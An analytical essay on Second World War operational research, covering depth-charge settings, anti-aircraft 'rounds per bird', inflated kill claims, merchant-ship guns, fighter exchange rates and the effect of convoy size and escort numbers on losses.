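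Williams's figures make it possible to estimate how many kills a compromise would lose. He found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was visible or had been out of sight for less than a quarter of a minute. He judged these U-boats to be potentially about ten times as important as targets as those that had been under for longer. If this means ten times the chance of a kill, then for every 100 attacks the first group contributes 40 × 10 = 400 units of possible success and the second 60 × 1 = 60. A setting that gave up every kill in the second group would keep 87 per cent of the possible sinkings, while one that suited only the second group would keep 13 per cent, even though that group made up the majority of attacks.

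Morse and Kimball report that the analysts expected changing the depth setting from 50 feet to 25 feet to at least triple the average attack's chance of success. The new setting became standard, and pilots were ordered not to drop charges on a submarine that had been under for more than half a minute. Within a few months, the attacks were more than twice as effective.

### How far the British accounts agree

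The Air Ministry's history supports the reasoning but gives different depths and dates, with no 50-foot stage. According to the history, crews in the first two years of the war usually set their charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet or after a one-second delay, and the pistol could not work at less than 100 feet when Williams made his study. A 25-foot pistol appeared only in July 1942. An account of the research section by Lancaster University also gives 100 feet as the old setting. The predicted tripling applies to a change from 50 feet and might not hold for a change from 100.

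The Air Ministry also gives a less dramatic account of the argument. A paper of December 1939 had already pointed out that many U-boats were on or near the surface when attacked, and that crews could expect little from attacking long-submerged ones. The command's air staff knew that surfaced targets mattered most. Williams showed how much the existing settings reduced the effectiveness of attacks, but the command still had to wait for a suitable pistol.

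The other possible solution was a more powerful charge. According to Lancaster University, the section found that the power of an explosion fell roughly with the square of the distance, which made the lethal radius hard to extend. If the effect is also proportional to the amount of explosive, killing at 80 feet instead of 20 takes 16 times as much explosive. Small increases in the lethal radius were still worthwhile, because the chance of catching part of a U-boat within it grows with the cube of the radius, so a 20 per cent increase raises the chance by 73 per cent.

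From April 1942 the command received charges filled with Torpex, a stronger explosive. The pistol followed three months later, so crews with the new setting also had a better charge than those of 1941. Any improvement over 1941 therefore can't be attributed entirely to the shallower setting.

The order to leave long-submerged U-boats alone also makes the result harder to interpret. On Williams's figures, a squadron that attacked only the favourable 40 per cent would sink 2.2 times as many U-boats per attack as one that attacked everything, but 13 per cent fewer from the same contacts, unless it used the saved charges on better targets. The actual order allowed attacks up to half a minute after the dive, so its effect was probably smaller. Still, some of the gain that Morse and Kimball describe as an increase in the effectiveness of attacks could have come from making fewer bad ones. An analyst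 who tracked all three stages would notice this, because attacks per contact would fall as sinkings per attack rose.

### Where the charges fell

Air attacks were still disappointing at the end of 1942. The air staff wanted a bigger bomb, while the research section preferred a larger number of small ones. Photographs of attacks showed that accuracy was a more urgent problem. Crews believed they were placing their charges within about 20 yards of the right point along the line of flight and 10 yards to either side, but the photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line and roughly half that to the side.

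Some of this error came from the official instructions, which stressed aiming ahead of the U-boat to allow for its movement while the charges fell. Each aircraft dropped its charges in a line, called a stick. When the section plotted all the measured attacks on one diagram, the centres of the sticks clustered around a point about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, so crews were aiming too far ahead. Analysts had now divided sinkings per attack again, into the chance of placing a charge near the U-boat and the chance that it would then explode at a lethal distance.

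The section also used the measured errors to recommend dropping the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36. A stick of six then covered 500 feet instead of 180, which made up for larger aiming errors but left wider gaps between explosions. The section calculated that the share of attacks that sank a U-boat would rise from 19 to 26 per cent, and Coastal Command adopted the new spacing in March 1943.

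In the summer of 1943 crews photographed about two-thirds of their attacks, but only about a quarter of all attacks produced pictures that the section could measure accurately. One common reason was that the U-boat wasn't in the picture. The measured errors therefore came mainly from attacks on visible U-boats, which were also the attacks most likely to succeed.

### Practice flights for bomber crews

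Morse and Kimball used a similar product to judge whether bomber crews should give up flying time for practice. They studied one command of very-long-range aircraft attacking Japan from June to November. During the first three months the command did not emphasise practice bombing. In the next three, crews spent a little more than 10 per cent of their operational time on it. The measure of effectiveness for one aircraft and its crew was:

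bombing hours per month × bomb load × share of bombs falling within 1,000 feet of the target

The product changed little during the first three months, then rose about tenfold between the beginning of September and the end of November. Morse and Kimball thought practice was the most important cause, but they conceded several others:

| Factor | What changed | Causes other than practice |
|---|---|---|
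| Hours in the air | About 70% more per aircraft in November than in June | More experienced maintenance staff, modified aircraft, cooler weather |
| Bomb load | Large rise in September and October | Standard procedures for stripping and weighing aircraft |
| Accuracy | Rise soon after practice increased | Formations that relied on a few specially trained lead crews, probably better weather |

Longer hours can't explain most of the improvement. A 70 per cent increase in hours alone would have multiplied the product by only 1.7, so bomb load and accuracy together must have risen about sixfold or more. Practice could have contributed to both, since experienced crews managed their fuel better and could carry less in reserve. Morse and Kimball doubted that weather was a major cause of the greater accuracy, because they would have expected its effect to appear in September and early October rather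 than later.

There was no similar command without extra practice for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the tenfold rise was due to practice. But if practice takes a tenth of the flying time, leaving 90 per cent for bombing, an 11 per cent rise in the product of bomb load and accuracy makes up for the loss. Practice could therefore have been worthwhile even if other changes produced nearly all of the improvement.

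The measure has a flaw that the U-boat product avoids. Multiplying hours by bomb load does not give the weight of bombs dropped, which depends on the number of missions. The score rises with the weight dropped if missions always take the same time, but a command could also raise it by sending aircraft on longer routes with the same bombs. Counting missions instead of hours would fix this, but the score would still not measure whether the targets were worth hitting.

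### When to multiply and when to add

Multiplication suits a chain in which every stage has to succeed. A squadron that finds many U-boats but never hits one sinks none, and multiplying by its hit rate of zero correctly gives zero. McCue criticises an introductory book on sonar for adding where it should have multiplied. The book defined a sonar's tactical performance as the performance of the equipment plus the quality of sound transmission through the ocean, so a set that didn't work would still score above zero in water that carried sound well.

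His criticism would not apply if both terms were in decibels, because decibels are logarithms, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. For the same reason, an analyst can add the shortfalls of successive stages in hemibels. If contacts per hour are one hemibel below what is possible and sinkings per attack are two below, the kill rate is three hemibels too low, a factor of about 30.

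Addition is right when separate routes lead to the same result and are measured in the same unit. For example, the number of U-boats sunk is the number sunk on the surface plus the number sunk after diving. The depth-setting calculation multiplied each group's share of the attacks by the chance that an attack in that group would succeed, then added the two products. Its weights were shares counted from the records, so anyone who disagreed with them could check them.

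McCue objects to weighted sums whose weights come from the analyst's judgement, especially when they combine things that have no common unit. He imagines a study that recommends large convoys because they score well on a weighted sum of "defensibility" and "capacity". The study would probably not persuade a commander who thought large convoys risked too many ships at once, because he could choose other weights and reach the opposite answer.

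Dividing one quality by another can also mislead. McCue notes that people sometimes compare aircraft by cost per pound, although both cost and weight are undesirable. A designer could improve that figure by adding ballast.

Sometimes an analyst can avoid choosing weights by working out what the separate results would produce together. McCue gives an example from baseball, where the usual way to rate a batter is to assign points to each kind of hit and add them up. Cover and Keilers instead treated everything a player had done at bat, in order, as the record of a whole team and counted the runs that team would have scored. Their figure matched average runs per game better than an elaborate weighted score did. The rules of the game determined the value of each hit, which could vary with what came before it.

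## Anti-aircraft guns: rounds per kill and ships saved

Blackett's group at Anti-Aircraft Command measured gunnery by dividing the number of shells fired by the number of aircraft destroyed, and called the result "rounds per bird". The measure needs no weights, and a lower figure is better. At 4,000 rounds per bird, each shell has one chance in 4,000 of bringing down an aircraft.

Rounds per kill was less reliable than it looked. A battery knew how many shells it had used, but the figure depended heavily on which targets the crews fired at and on whether anyone could check the kills they claimed. It also didn't measure how well the guns protected their targets from bombs, which was their main purpose.

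### Aiming at an aircraft nobody could see

The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division, which defended south-east England outside London, reported in *Some Problems and Achievements of Anti-Aircraft Gunnery during the Battle of Britain* (1941) that German high-level bombers generally attacked from between 16,000 and 20,000 feet in the summer of 1940. Sound takes about 15 seconds to come down from 16,000 feet, and in that time a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about four-fifths of a mile. The shell then needs time to climb. Spartacus Educational's *Anti-Aircraft Weapons* illustrates both delays with a raider over London. When people hear it over Crystal Palace, it is already over Dulwich, and the gunners have to aim at Parliament Square to hit it.

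Heavy gun sites therefore had a predictor, a machine that calculated where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. By day the crew could follow the target by eye. The division tried several other methods for use at night or in cloud. When searchlight beams crossed near an aircraft without lighting it up, the crew could follow the crossing point with the predictor and take the range from a gun-laying radar set. They could also feed the radar's bearings and ranges straight into the predictor. The third method was the barrage, in which several sites fired together at a point, along a line or over an area that the bombers had to fly through.

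The division's figures for the first fourteen months of the war show how much this mattered:

| Guns and targets | Rounds per aircraft claimed |
|---|---|
| Light Bofors guns | 200 |
| Heavy guns, target seen | 298 |
| Heavy guns, target unseen or barrage fire | 2,444 |

Heavy guns used about eight times as many shells per claim when their crews couldn't see the target. The Bofors figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because a Bofors fired a much smaller shell and engaged low-flying aircraft. In working out ammunition stocks for the expeditionary force, British planners had allowed 500 heavy rounds or 200 light ones for each aircraft destroyed. This allowance was right for the Bofors and generous for heavy guns in daylight, but far too low for heavy guns firing blind.

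### The fall from 20,000 to 4,000

Histories of operational research usually credit Blackett's group with cutting rounds per bird from about 20,000 to about 4,000. Other figures for the same months give a more complicated picture:

| Month | Rounds per aircraft | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1940 | 344 | All guns, aircraft claimed | 6th Anti-Aircraft Division |
| August 1940 | 232 | All guns, aircraft claimed | 6th Anti-Aircraft Division |
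| September 1940 | 1,798 | All guns, aircraft claimed | 6th Anti-Aircraft Division |
| September 1940 | 30,000 | Heavy shells, estimate of aircraft brought down | Spartacus Educational |
| October 1940 | 11,000 | As above | Spartacus Educational |
| January 1941 | 4,000 | As above | Spartacus Educational |

The two September figures, 30,000 rounds per aircraft and 1,798 rounds per claim, differ by a factor of nearly 17. The guns fired 260,000 heavy shells that month, which would have brought down about nine aircraft at the first rate and produced about 145 claims at the second. Gunners must have made more than 145 claims, because the 1,798 figure also includes light ammunition. Exaggerated claims could explain part of the difference, but they would have to be sixteen times too high to explain all of it. The estimate of 30,000 comes from an account of the night barrage over London, so it may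 leave out aircraft shot down by day.

A starting point of 20,000 rounds per aircraft must therefore refer to the night bombing that began in earnest in September. In July gunners were claiming an aircraft for every 344 rounds, so the real figure could have been 20,000 only if they had exaggerated almost sixtyfold. The difference between 20,000 and 30,000 matters less, because with only about nine aircraft brought down, the guns' underlying rate could have been anywhere between about 15,000 and 65,000 rounds per aircraft.

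Rounds per claim rose about eightfold between August and September because gunners were firing at night, at bombers they couldn't see, and not because their skill had fallen by that much. Suppose a force of heavy guns needs 298 rounds per claim against seen targets and 2,444 against unseen ones, as in the division's figures. If 95 per cent of its shells go to unseen targets, it will average 1,798 rounds per claim, and the other 5 per cent of its shells will produce about 30 per cent of its claims. A commander could lower the average to 298 by ordering his crews to stop firing at unseen targets, but the guns would then bring down 70 per cent fewer aircraft.

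A change in the kind of firing probably helped in the following months too. In January 1941 the Bay of Plenty Times (1941), a New Zealand newspaper, reported an unnamed Army authority as saying that the guns were using the barrage less and aiming every shell at a target. He said they could now bring down an aircraft with a third of the ammunition they had needed early in the war. Part of that saving could have come from firing fewer barrages.

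Aimed fire at night was possible only because the equipment had improved. The 6th Division had 21 gun-laying radar sets when the Battle of Britain began and added 14 by October. At first the sets gave only bearing and range. An attachment that also measured elevation appeared towards the end of the German offensive. The sets needed skilled attention, and in a despatch printed by The Gazette, General Pile, who led Anti-Aircraft Command, called the work of the young radar-trained scientists at the gun sites invaluable. He praised the command's operational research group in the same terms. The Army later extended the group's work to all forms of land warfare.

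It's hard to say how much of the fall was due to Blackett's group. The group was only about a month old in October, when the estimate had already dropped from 30,000 to 11,000, a factor of 2.7. By January it had dropped by about the same factor again, to 4,000. The group could have contributed to the second drop but had little time to influence the first, which came while the command was still learning how to fight at night.

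### Coastal batteries and the search for wreckage

The count of shells fired was reliable, but the count of aircraft destroyed began as gunners' claims. According to a well-known story, Blackett's group compared regions and found that coastal batteries seemed about twice as efficient as inland ones, needing only half as many rounds per aircraft. The difference arose because the command could reject an inland battery's claim if searchers found no wreckage, whereas claims over the sea stood because there was no wreckage to search for.

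An inland battery and an equally good coastal battery might each fire 8,000 shells, claim four aircraft and destroy two. Searchers find two wrecks near the inland battery, so its figure is 4,000 rounds per kill. The coastal battery's claims cannot be checked because wrecks fall into the sea, so all four stand and its figure is 2,000. An officer who trusted these figures might wrongly conclude that the coastal crews had a better technique and send inland crews to learn it.

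The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much gunners exaggerated. If the coastal batteries were really no better, gunners whose claims nobody could check were reporting about twice as many kills as they made. The estimate assumes that both kinds of battery faced equally difficult targets, which may not be true. The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division reported that German fighters and dive-bombers tried to destroy the barrage balloons at Dover and gave the guns there excellent targets, so some of the coastal advantage could have been real.

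It also assumes that searchers found every aircraft the inland guns destroyed. A bomber hit over London might fly on and crash in the Channel, where it would not count. If one in three fatally damaged bombers got that far, two wrecks on land would mean three aircraft destroyed. The Army authority in the Bay of Plenty Times insisted that the guns destroyed many aircraft that nobody claimed. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some such losses must have occurred. The true number destroyed therefore usually lies between the count of wrecks, which is likely to be too low, and the count of claims, which is likely to be too high.

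Finding a wreck did not establish whether fighters or guns had shot the aircraft down, since both often engaged the same raid. According to the official historian who edited the division's report, German records made after each action do not separate losses to guns from other losses, except in a few cases. Historians can therefore use them to check how far the defences as a whole exaggerated their claims, but not to correct the gunners' score.

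He compared the total claims with the Luftwaffe's administrative records. The claims were often accurate or even too low in quiet periods, but nearly always too high, sometimes grossly, in busy ones. He adds that this was broadly true of every air force and air defence system he had been able to check.

An error that grows with the amount of fighting is worse than a constant one. If gunners always claimed twice as many aircraft as they destroyed, rounds per claim would be half the true rounds per kill every month, but an analyst could still see whether the guns were improving. Between July and August 1940, rounds per claim fell by about a third, from 344 to 232. But the fighting was heavier in August, and if the ratio of claims to aircraft destroyed was one and a half times July's, the gunners' shooting had not improved.

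The published claims gave the guns' share of all aircraft destroyed, a ratio less sensitive to exaggerated claims. *One in Seven*, a newspaper report of November 1940, credited the guns with 357 aircraft in thirteen weeks, or one in every seven German aircraft destroyed since the air attacks on Britain began. If gunners and fighter pilots exaggerated by the same proportion, the guns' share is still correct. Exaggeration does distort rounds per bird, which divides an exact number of shells by an uncertain number of aircraft. The share is also distorted if one group's claims are checked more strictly, as those of the inland batteries were, or if both groups claim the same aircraft.

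Checking wreckage, or the video recordings some armed forces now use to confirm kills, can correct the number of aircraft in the rounds-per-kill ratio, but it can't show whether destroying aircraft was the right thing to count.

### Guns on merchant ships

German aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean at the beginning of the war, and the British put anti-aircraft guns and crews on some of them. The guns were expensive and were needed elsewhere. A single gun with a briefly trained crew had very little chance of hitting an aircraft, although it made the sailors feel safer. Morse and Kimball report that the argument over whether to keep arming merchant ships was unresolved after nearly a year.

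The first analysis seemed to favour removing the guns, because the ships shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. Even this figure was uncertain, because wreckage could seldom confirm a claimed kill at sea.

But a bomber crew that faced a 4 per cent risk of being shot down on every attack would have only an even chance of surviving 17 attacks. Pilots therefore had good reason to release their bombs early or turn away, and either would help the ship even when the gunners missed.

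Because the guns were meant to protect the ship, the analysts then compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no gun or did not use it. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* reports that level bombers sank 25 per cent of the ships that did not fire and 10 per cent of those that did. Morse and Kimball write that gunfire considerably reduced the accuracy of low-level attacks, and that the results for dive-bombing were the same.

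If gunfire caused the whole difference, the guns saved 15 ships in 100 level attacks. At the overall rate of 4 per cent, they also shot down four aircraft. Morse and Kimball say that the new figures settled the question in favour of the guns.

The comparison does not control for several things. Some silent ships had guns but didn't use them, perhaps because the attacker surprised the crew. A pilot who achieves surprise can also fly straight and aim carefully, so these ships would have been in greater danger even if they had fired. Suppose guns had no effect, and bombers sank 10 per cent of the ships whose crews saw them coming and 40 per cent of those they surprised. If they surprised half of the silent ships and none of those that fired, they would sink 25 per cent of the silent ships and 10 per cent of those that fired, the same percentages as in the study.

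To explain the whole gap, surprise would have to multiply the chance of sinking by at least 2.5, from 10 to 25 per cent, even if bombers had surprised every silent ship. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one factor, and the results for dive-bombing make it less likely that the guns had no effect.

A smaller bias could still affect the decision. Morse and Kimball estimated that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the chance of sinking by a factor of more than two, and the observed factor was 2.5. If surprise or something else accounted for 5 of the 25 percentage points, the guns would have cut the chance from 20 to 10 per cent, a factor of only two. Cost mattered in such decisions, and the same chapter of their book describes anti-torpedo nets that saved ships but did not repay their cost.

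Other differences between the ships could bias the result in either direction. If the Navy gave guns first to large or valuable ships, these may also have been faster, harder to sink or better escorted, but they may have attracted more determined attacks. A ship disabled by the first bomb might also never have had a chance to fire, and it would then be counted among the ships that did not fire, when it did not fire because it had been hit.

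How much of the difference could be due to chance depends on the number of ships attacked. With 100 attacks in each group, a gap as large as that between 25 and 10 per cent would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. With 30 in each group, it would arise about one time in eight.

Analysts could have removed the problem of surprise by comparing armed ships with unarmed ones, whether or not the armed ships fired. Both groups would then have included ships that bombers surprised. This comparison would probably have shown a smaller benefit, because it would include armed ships that did not fire. But it would have matched the Admiralty's decision more closely, since the Admiralty could choose which ships to arm but not which crews would see the aircraft in time. The best test would have been to assign the available guns by lot among similar ships while there were too few for all of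 them.

Even a perfect comparison of armed and unarmed ships could overstate the benefit of guns to the whole merchant fleet. A pilot driven off by an armed ship might attack an unarmed one nearby instead. The figures would then show a large advantage for armed ships, although the fleet as a whole was no safer. The fleet would gain only if the pilot went home, missed, or found every ship in reach firing at him.

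### What gunfire did to bombers over land

Gunners ashore believed that their fire also spoiled attacks. According to the 6th Anti-Aircraft Division, formations of high-level bombers first climbed while holding their course, then opened out, and under heavy fire scattered, which gave fighters their best opportunity to attack. Shell bursts also showed fighter pilots where the enemy was, even when the guns could not reach him.

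Rounds per bird doesn't measure any of this. If a battery breaks up a formation and fighters then shoot down two of the stragglers, the fighters are credited with both kills, and the battery's shells only raise its rounds per bird. The guns' success can even make the figure worse. On 8 September 1940, the first four shells from a site south of the Thames brought down the three leading aircraft of a formation of 15, and the others turned back and scattered their bombs over the countryside. The bombers' close formation made this possible. Once they had spread out, further shells would have been much less likely to hit anything, although the raid had already failed.

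The division also reports that fire from light guns almost always disconcerted dive-bombers, so few dropped their bombs accurately. At Hornchurch aerodrome, gunfire twice broke up an attack while fighters were refuelling on the ground, and the bombs damaged no buildings or aircraft. A count of aircraft destroyed would reflect little of either success.

The measure also did not account for the gunners' first duty, to avoid shooting at their own side. Crews could fire by day only at aircraft that they had identified as hostile "beyond reasonable doubt" or that had committed a hostile act, and they had to stop when fighters closed in. The division admits that caution sometimes made them fire late or not at all, and that better training in recognition would have raised the number of aircraft destroyed. A battery could have improved its rounds per bird by taking more risks with friendly aircraft,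 since the formula has no penalty for hitting them.

At night, kills were even less of a reason to use the guns. German bombers reached London almost unopposed for three nights before the guns began a continuous barrage. General Pile admitted that the barrage was not effective at destroying aircraft, and an officer who judged it by rounds per kill would have stopped it. Pile thought it important because "it bucked people up tremendously". Spartacus Educational says that it also seems to have made bombers fly higher and some of them turn back.

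Planners already assumed that guns would deter raids, so the idea was not invented afterwards to excuse misses. The planners who allowed 500 heavy rounds per aircraft also assumed that each gun would fire less as the number of guns grew, because a stronger defence would drive more raids away. They admitted that the size of this effect was conjectural.

The deterrent effect of anti-aircraft fire was still conjecture in 1940, and the evidence for it has serious weaknesses. Most of it comes from the gunners, whose division was reporting on its own performance. They remembered the raids that turned back under fire but did not compare them systematically with raids that met no fire. Some crews turned back because of cloud, engine trouble or fighters, and a gunner who saw them go may well have believed that he was responsible.

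Several defences were credited with forcing bombers higher. The division credits searchlights with this effect, but admits that their activity was difficult to measure. The official historian thinks that merely knowing a target had guns tended to keep all but the boldest crews at relatively safe heights. Both may be right, but an observer who sees a bomber at 20,000 feet can't tell how much of its height is due to each defence. The division concluded that guns could not completely deny an area to determined attackers, however well their crews operated them.

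A spoiled attack could still do harm, especially if the target was a dock in London, near houses, rather than an aerodrome among fields. Bombs that missed the dock might fall on the houses, and the guns would then have protected the dock without reducing the number of people killed.

*Critique of Air Defense Measures of Effectiveness*, an early 1960s management journal article, tests such measures against the purpose of air defence and gives examples of convenient ones that led to wrong conclusions. For the guns of 1940, a better measure would have been the share of bombs that fell close enough to damage their target, with and without gunfire. This is harder to obtain than the merchant-ship figures, because each attack on a ship had one obvious target and a clear result, and ships without guns provided a comparison. Over land, an analyst had to guess what the bombers were aiming at, and most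 of the important targets were defended.

The start of the London barrage offers a partial substitute, since an analyst could compare the last nights before it with the first nights of firing. The comparison would need records of how high the bombers flew and how many turned back, and it would have to allow for weather and changes in the German plan. Three nights is also a very short period for judging what bombers did when nobody fired at them.

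If a bomb's average error grows in proportion to the height of release, a climb from 16,000 to 20,000 feet makes the error 25 per cent larger. The same bombs are then spread over an area about 1.56 times as large, so a small target such as a factory receives about 36 per cent fewer hits, even if the guns destroy no aircraft. The same climb would hardly change the number of bombs that fell somewhere in London.

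## Exchange rates and the size of convoys

The exchange rate is enemy losses divided by own losses. A force that destroys 30 aircraft and loses 10 has an exchange rate of three. Morse and Kimball thought the measure useful in every form of warfare, because a commander who knows it can estimate the losses from an operation and weigh them against the benefits.

An exchange rate is easiest to interpret when both sides lose the same kind of thing, as in combat between fighter aircraft. The number of U-boats sunk per merchant ship sunk can show whether the defence is improving, but judging whether the exchange is favourable also requires deciding how many merchant ships a U-boat is worth.

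### Ten Japanese fighters for one American

In 1943 and 1944, American fighters in the Pacific had an exchange rate of about ten against Japanese fighters, which Morse and Kimball called surprisingly high. One possible explanation was that the Americans outnumbered the Japanese. If every aircraft in a battle can shoot at every opponent, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies it faces. Doubling the American force then doubles Japanese losses and leaves American losses unchanged, so the exchange rate doubles. A force that outnumbered its opponents ten to one could therefore have an exchange rate of ten even if its pilots were no better.

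If the battle instead breaks up into duels, both sides' losses are proportional to the size of the smaller force, and the exchange rate doesn't depend on numbers. The records fitted this duel model better. The Japanese lost about the same percentage of their fighters however many took part, while the percentage of American fighters lost rose with the number of Japanese and fell with the number of Americans. Both sides' losses were therefore proportional to the number of Japanese fighters, as the model predicts when the Japanese are the smaller force.

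That left training, experience and aircraft. American pilots had trained for longer, but nobody had measured how much this helped. The research group at RAF Fighter Command had found that a pilot's chance of being shot down fell to about a third between his first combat and his sixth. A US Army Air Forces group had found that his chance of shooting down an enemy, once in combat, rose by 50 per cent or more with experience. The Spitfire 9 had about twice the exchange rate of the Spitfire 5 against German fighters, probably because it was about 40 knots faster.

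A pilot who is a third as likely as a novice to be shot down and 1.5 times as likely to score has 4.5 times the novice's exchange rate. If a better aircraft doubles that, the combined factor is nine, which nearly explains the Pacific figure without any contribution from training. But not every American was a veteran and not every Japanese pilot was a novice, so experience probably contributed less than a factor of 4.5. Factors of 2 for experience, 2 for aircraft and 2.5 for training also multiply to ten. It is impossible to tell from the ratio alone which explanation is right, although each suggests a different way to keep the advantage.

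Selection may explain part of the effect of experience, because weaker pilots were more likely to die before their sixth combat. Suppose half the pilots have a 12 per cent chance of being shot down in each combat, the other half have a 2 per cent chance, and nobody learns. The average risk then falls from 7 per cent in the first combat to 5.7 per cent in the sixth. This is a fall of about a fifth, much less than the two-thirds that Fighter Command's group found, so pilots probably did learn.

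To separate the causes, analysts would have needed to compare pilots with different training who flew the same aircraft, and similar pilots who flew different aircraft. Morse and Kimball recommended further such analysis. The ratio's accuracy also depends on the count of Japanese losses. If that count came from pilots' claims and the claims were double the actual losses, the true exchange rate was five.

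### Five ships from a convoy of 20 or 50

The analysts studied convoy attacks in the North Atlantic during 1941 and 1942. By then U-boats were hunting in wolf packs, which spread out in a line across a convoy's likely path and gathered when one U-boat sighted it. Conditions were fairly stable because the Allies did not yet have escort carriers, small aircraft carriers that sailed with convoys.

When the analysts sorted the attacks by convoy size, the average number of merchant ships sunk per attack was about the same in each group, although the largest convoys were nearly three times the size of the smallest. The average numbers of escorts and U-boats were also about the same in each group, so differences in them did not mask an effect of convoy size.

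Judged by losses per attack, large convoys had no advantage. *Safety in Numbers*, a worked example based on Sternhell and Thorndike's statistics, gives an average loss of five ships when U-boats attacked a 50-ship convoy in 1941. If a 20-ship convoy also lost five, that was 25 per cent of its ships, compared with 10 per cent for the larger convoy. Morse and Kimball called this the fundamental fact that made convoys profitable.

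This percentage describes only convoys that U-boats attacked. Sailing the same ships in half as many convoys reduces losses only if there are fewer attacks or each attack sinks fewer ships. If six attacks sink five ships each, 30 ships are lost, whether the attacks fall on six convoys or three.

The number of attacks probably fell, because a convoy is only a little easier to find than a single ship. Sternhell and Thorndike estimated that a large convoy's spread increased a submarine's sweep rate by about 50 per cent, although a sighting offered 50 targets instead of one. *Safety in Numbers* gives a 50-ship convoy a 67 per cent chance of being sighted and each of 50 independent ships a 25 per cent chance. If a sighted convoy loses five ships, the expected losses are 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 ships in convoy and 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 sailing alone. The second figure assumes that a U-boat sinks every lone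 ship it sights. This favours the convoy, but the convoy would still lose fewer ships unless nearly three-quarters of the lone ships sighted escaped.

Percentages also showed the value of convoys against mines. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes a post-war study of British waters between January and April 1940, which divided the number of ships sunk by the number that sailed. The loss rate for independent ships was at least 6.7 times that for ships in convoy. Mines don't search for ships, so this advantage must have had a cause other than convoys being harder to find.

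### Why escorts count twice

The analysts also sorted the attacks by the number of U-boats, *n*, and the number of escorts, *c*. The number of merchant ships sunk per attack, *k*, rose in proportion to *n* and fell roughly in proportion to *c*. The number of U-boats sunk per attack, *l*, rose in proportion to both. If *a* and *b* are constants, then:

*k* = *an*/*c*

*l* = *bnc*

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the exchange rate:

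*l*/*k* = (*b*/*a*) *c*²

The number of U-boats cancels out of the exchange rate, which is the ratio of U-boats sunk to merchant ships sunk. Doubling the escorts halves the merchant ships sunk and doubles the U-boats sunk, so the exchange rate quadruples.

For an example, let *a* be 5 and *b* be 0.01, and suppose that 180 merchant ships and 36 escorts cross the Atlantic. They can sail as six convoys or as three, and each convoy meets one pack:

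| | Six convoys of 30, packs of 6 | Three convoys of 60, packs of 6 | Three convoys of 60, packs of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts per convoy | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Merchant ships sunk per attack | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Merchant ships sunk in total | 30 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Share of merchant ships lost | 17% | 4% | 8% |
| U-boats sunk in total | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| U-boats sunk per merchant ship | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

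In the last column the Germans respond to larger convoys by forming larger packs, so 36 U-boats attack in total, as in the first column. Compared with that column, total ship losses have halved and U-boat losses have doubled. An officer who watched only the number of ships sunk per attack would see no benefit from the larger convoys, because it is still five.

The benefit depends on keeping all the escorts when convoys merge, but the Royal Navy's existing rule assigned fewer to the merged convoy. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the rule gave a convoy of *N* ships 3 + *N*/10 escorts, on the assumption that this made convoys of all sizes about equally safe. Three convoys of 20 would have five escorts each, while one convoy of 60 would have nine. Blackett pointed out that if the three smaller convoys merged and kept all their escorts, the 60 ships would have 15. If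 the rule was right, the merged convoy would be safer than the three small ones, or it could release six escorts for other work. This contradicted the common view that small convoys were safer.

Morse and Kimball report that the authorities increased the average size of convoys after seeing these figures, and that the eventual gain was much greater than predicted. In their account, the exchange rate rose until attacking North Atlantic convoys was no longer worthwhile and the U-boats went elsewhere.

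This probably overstates the effect of convoy size. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, attribute the Allied success of spring 1943 to a long accumulation of improvements in escort numbers, weapons, sensors, training, tactics and air cover. The Allies sank 42 U-boats that May. Because all of these factors were changing, a rise in the exchange rate can't show how much larger convoys contributed.

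### How far to trust the square

Morse and Kimball admitted that grouping attacks by number of escorts also partly grouped them by pack size. The number of ships sunk fluctuated widely. They wrote that it was "perhaps allowable" to treat losses as inversely proportional to the number of escorts.

Such a mixture can hide a real effect or create a false one. Suppose the formula is right, but convoys with ten escorts happen to meet packs of ten U-boats while those with five meet packs of five. Both groups lose the same number of ships, so the extra escorts look useless. If escorts had no effect but the better-protected convoys met packs half as large, their losses would be halved and the escorts would appear to be the reason. One remedy is to compare ships sunk per U-boat, *k*/*n*, at each escort strength. This removes the effect of pack size if losses are proportional to it.

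The formula also fails when a convoy has very few escorts. With *a* at 5, it gives 40 ships sunk when a pack of eight attacks a convoy with one escort, even if the convoy had only 30 ships. Morse and Kimball said that the formula did not seem to hold for a single escort, and that their equations did not extend to very small or very large numbers.

U-boat sinkings were the less reliable part of the calculation because they were rare. In the example, an attack by six U-boats on a convoy with six escorts sinks 0.36 of a U-boat on average, and the same attack on a convoy with 12 escorts sinks 0.72. Thirty attacks of each kind would produce about 11 and 22 sinkings. If the extra escorts made no difference, the convoys with 12 escorts would still account for 22 or more of the 33 sinkings about 4 per cent of the time. Sixty attacks would therefore be barely enough to establish that more escorts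 sank more U-boats, and too few to show whether sinkings rose in proportion to the number of escorts. If doubling the escorts multiplied sinkings by 1.4 and divided ship losses by 1.4, the exchange rate would double instead of quadrupling.

Three convoys from the following winter show how much individual battles varied:

| Convoy | Escorts | Merchant ships lost | U-boats sunk by the escort |
|---|---|---|---|
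| SC 107, November 1942 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| ONS 154, December 1942 | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| SC 118, February 1943 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The figures for SC 107 come from Lloyd and colleagues, and the others from *Numbers are Essential*, a history of the Atlantic battle in early 1943. The figures show the expected pattern, and the illustrative constants fit ONS 154 very well. For 18 U-boats and six escorts, the constants give losses of 15 merchant ships and about one U-boat. But SC 107's escort was just as large and sank no U-boats.

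The escorts differed in radar and crews as well as in number. Most of SC 107's escorts lacked radar that could detect surfaced U-boats at night, while ONS 154's had new sets. British authorities blamed the losses of ONS 154 on the poor training of its Canadian escorts, whereas SC 118 had a British escort. Comparing six escorts with nine therefore partly meant comparing crews. Even with a very strong escort, SC 118 lost 11 ships.

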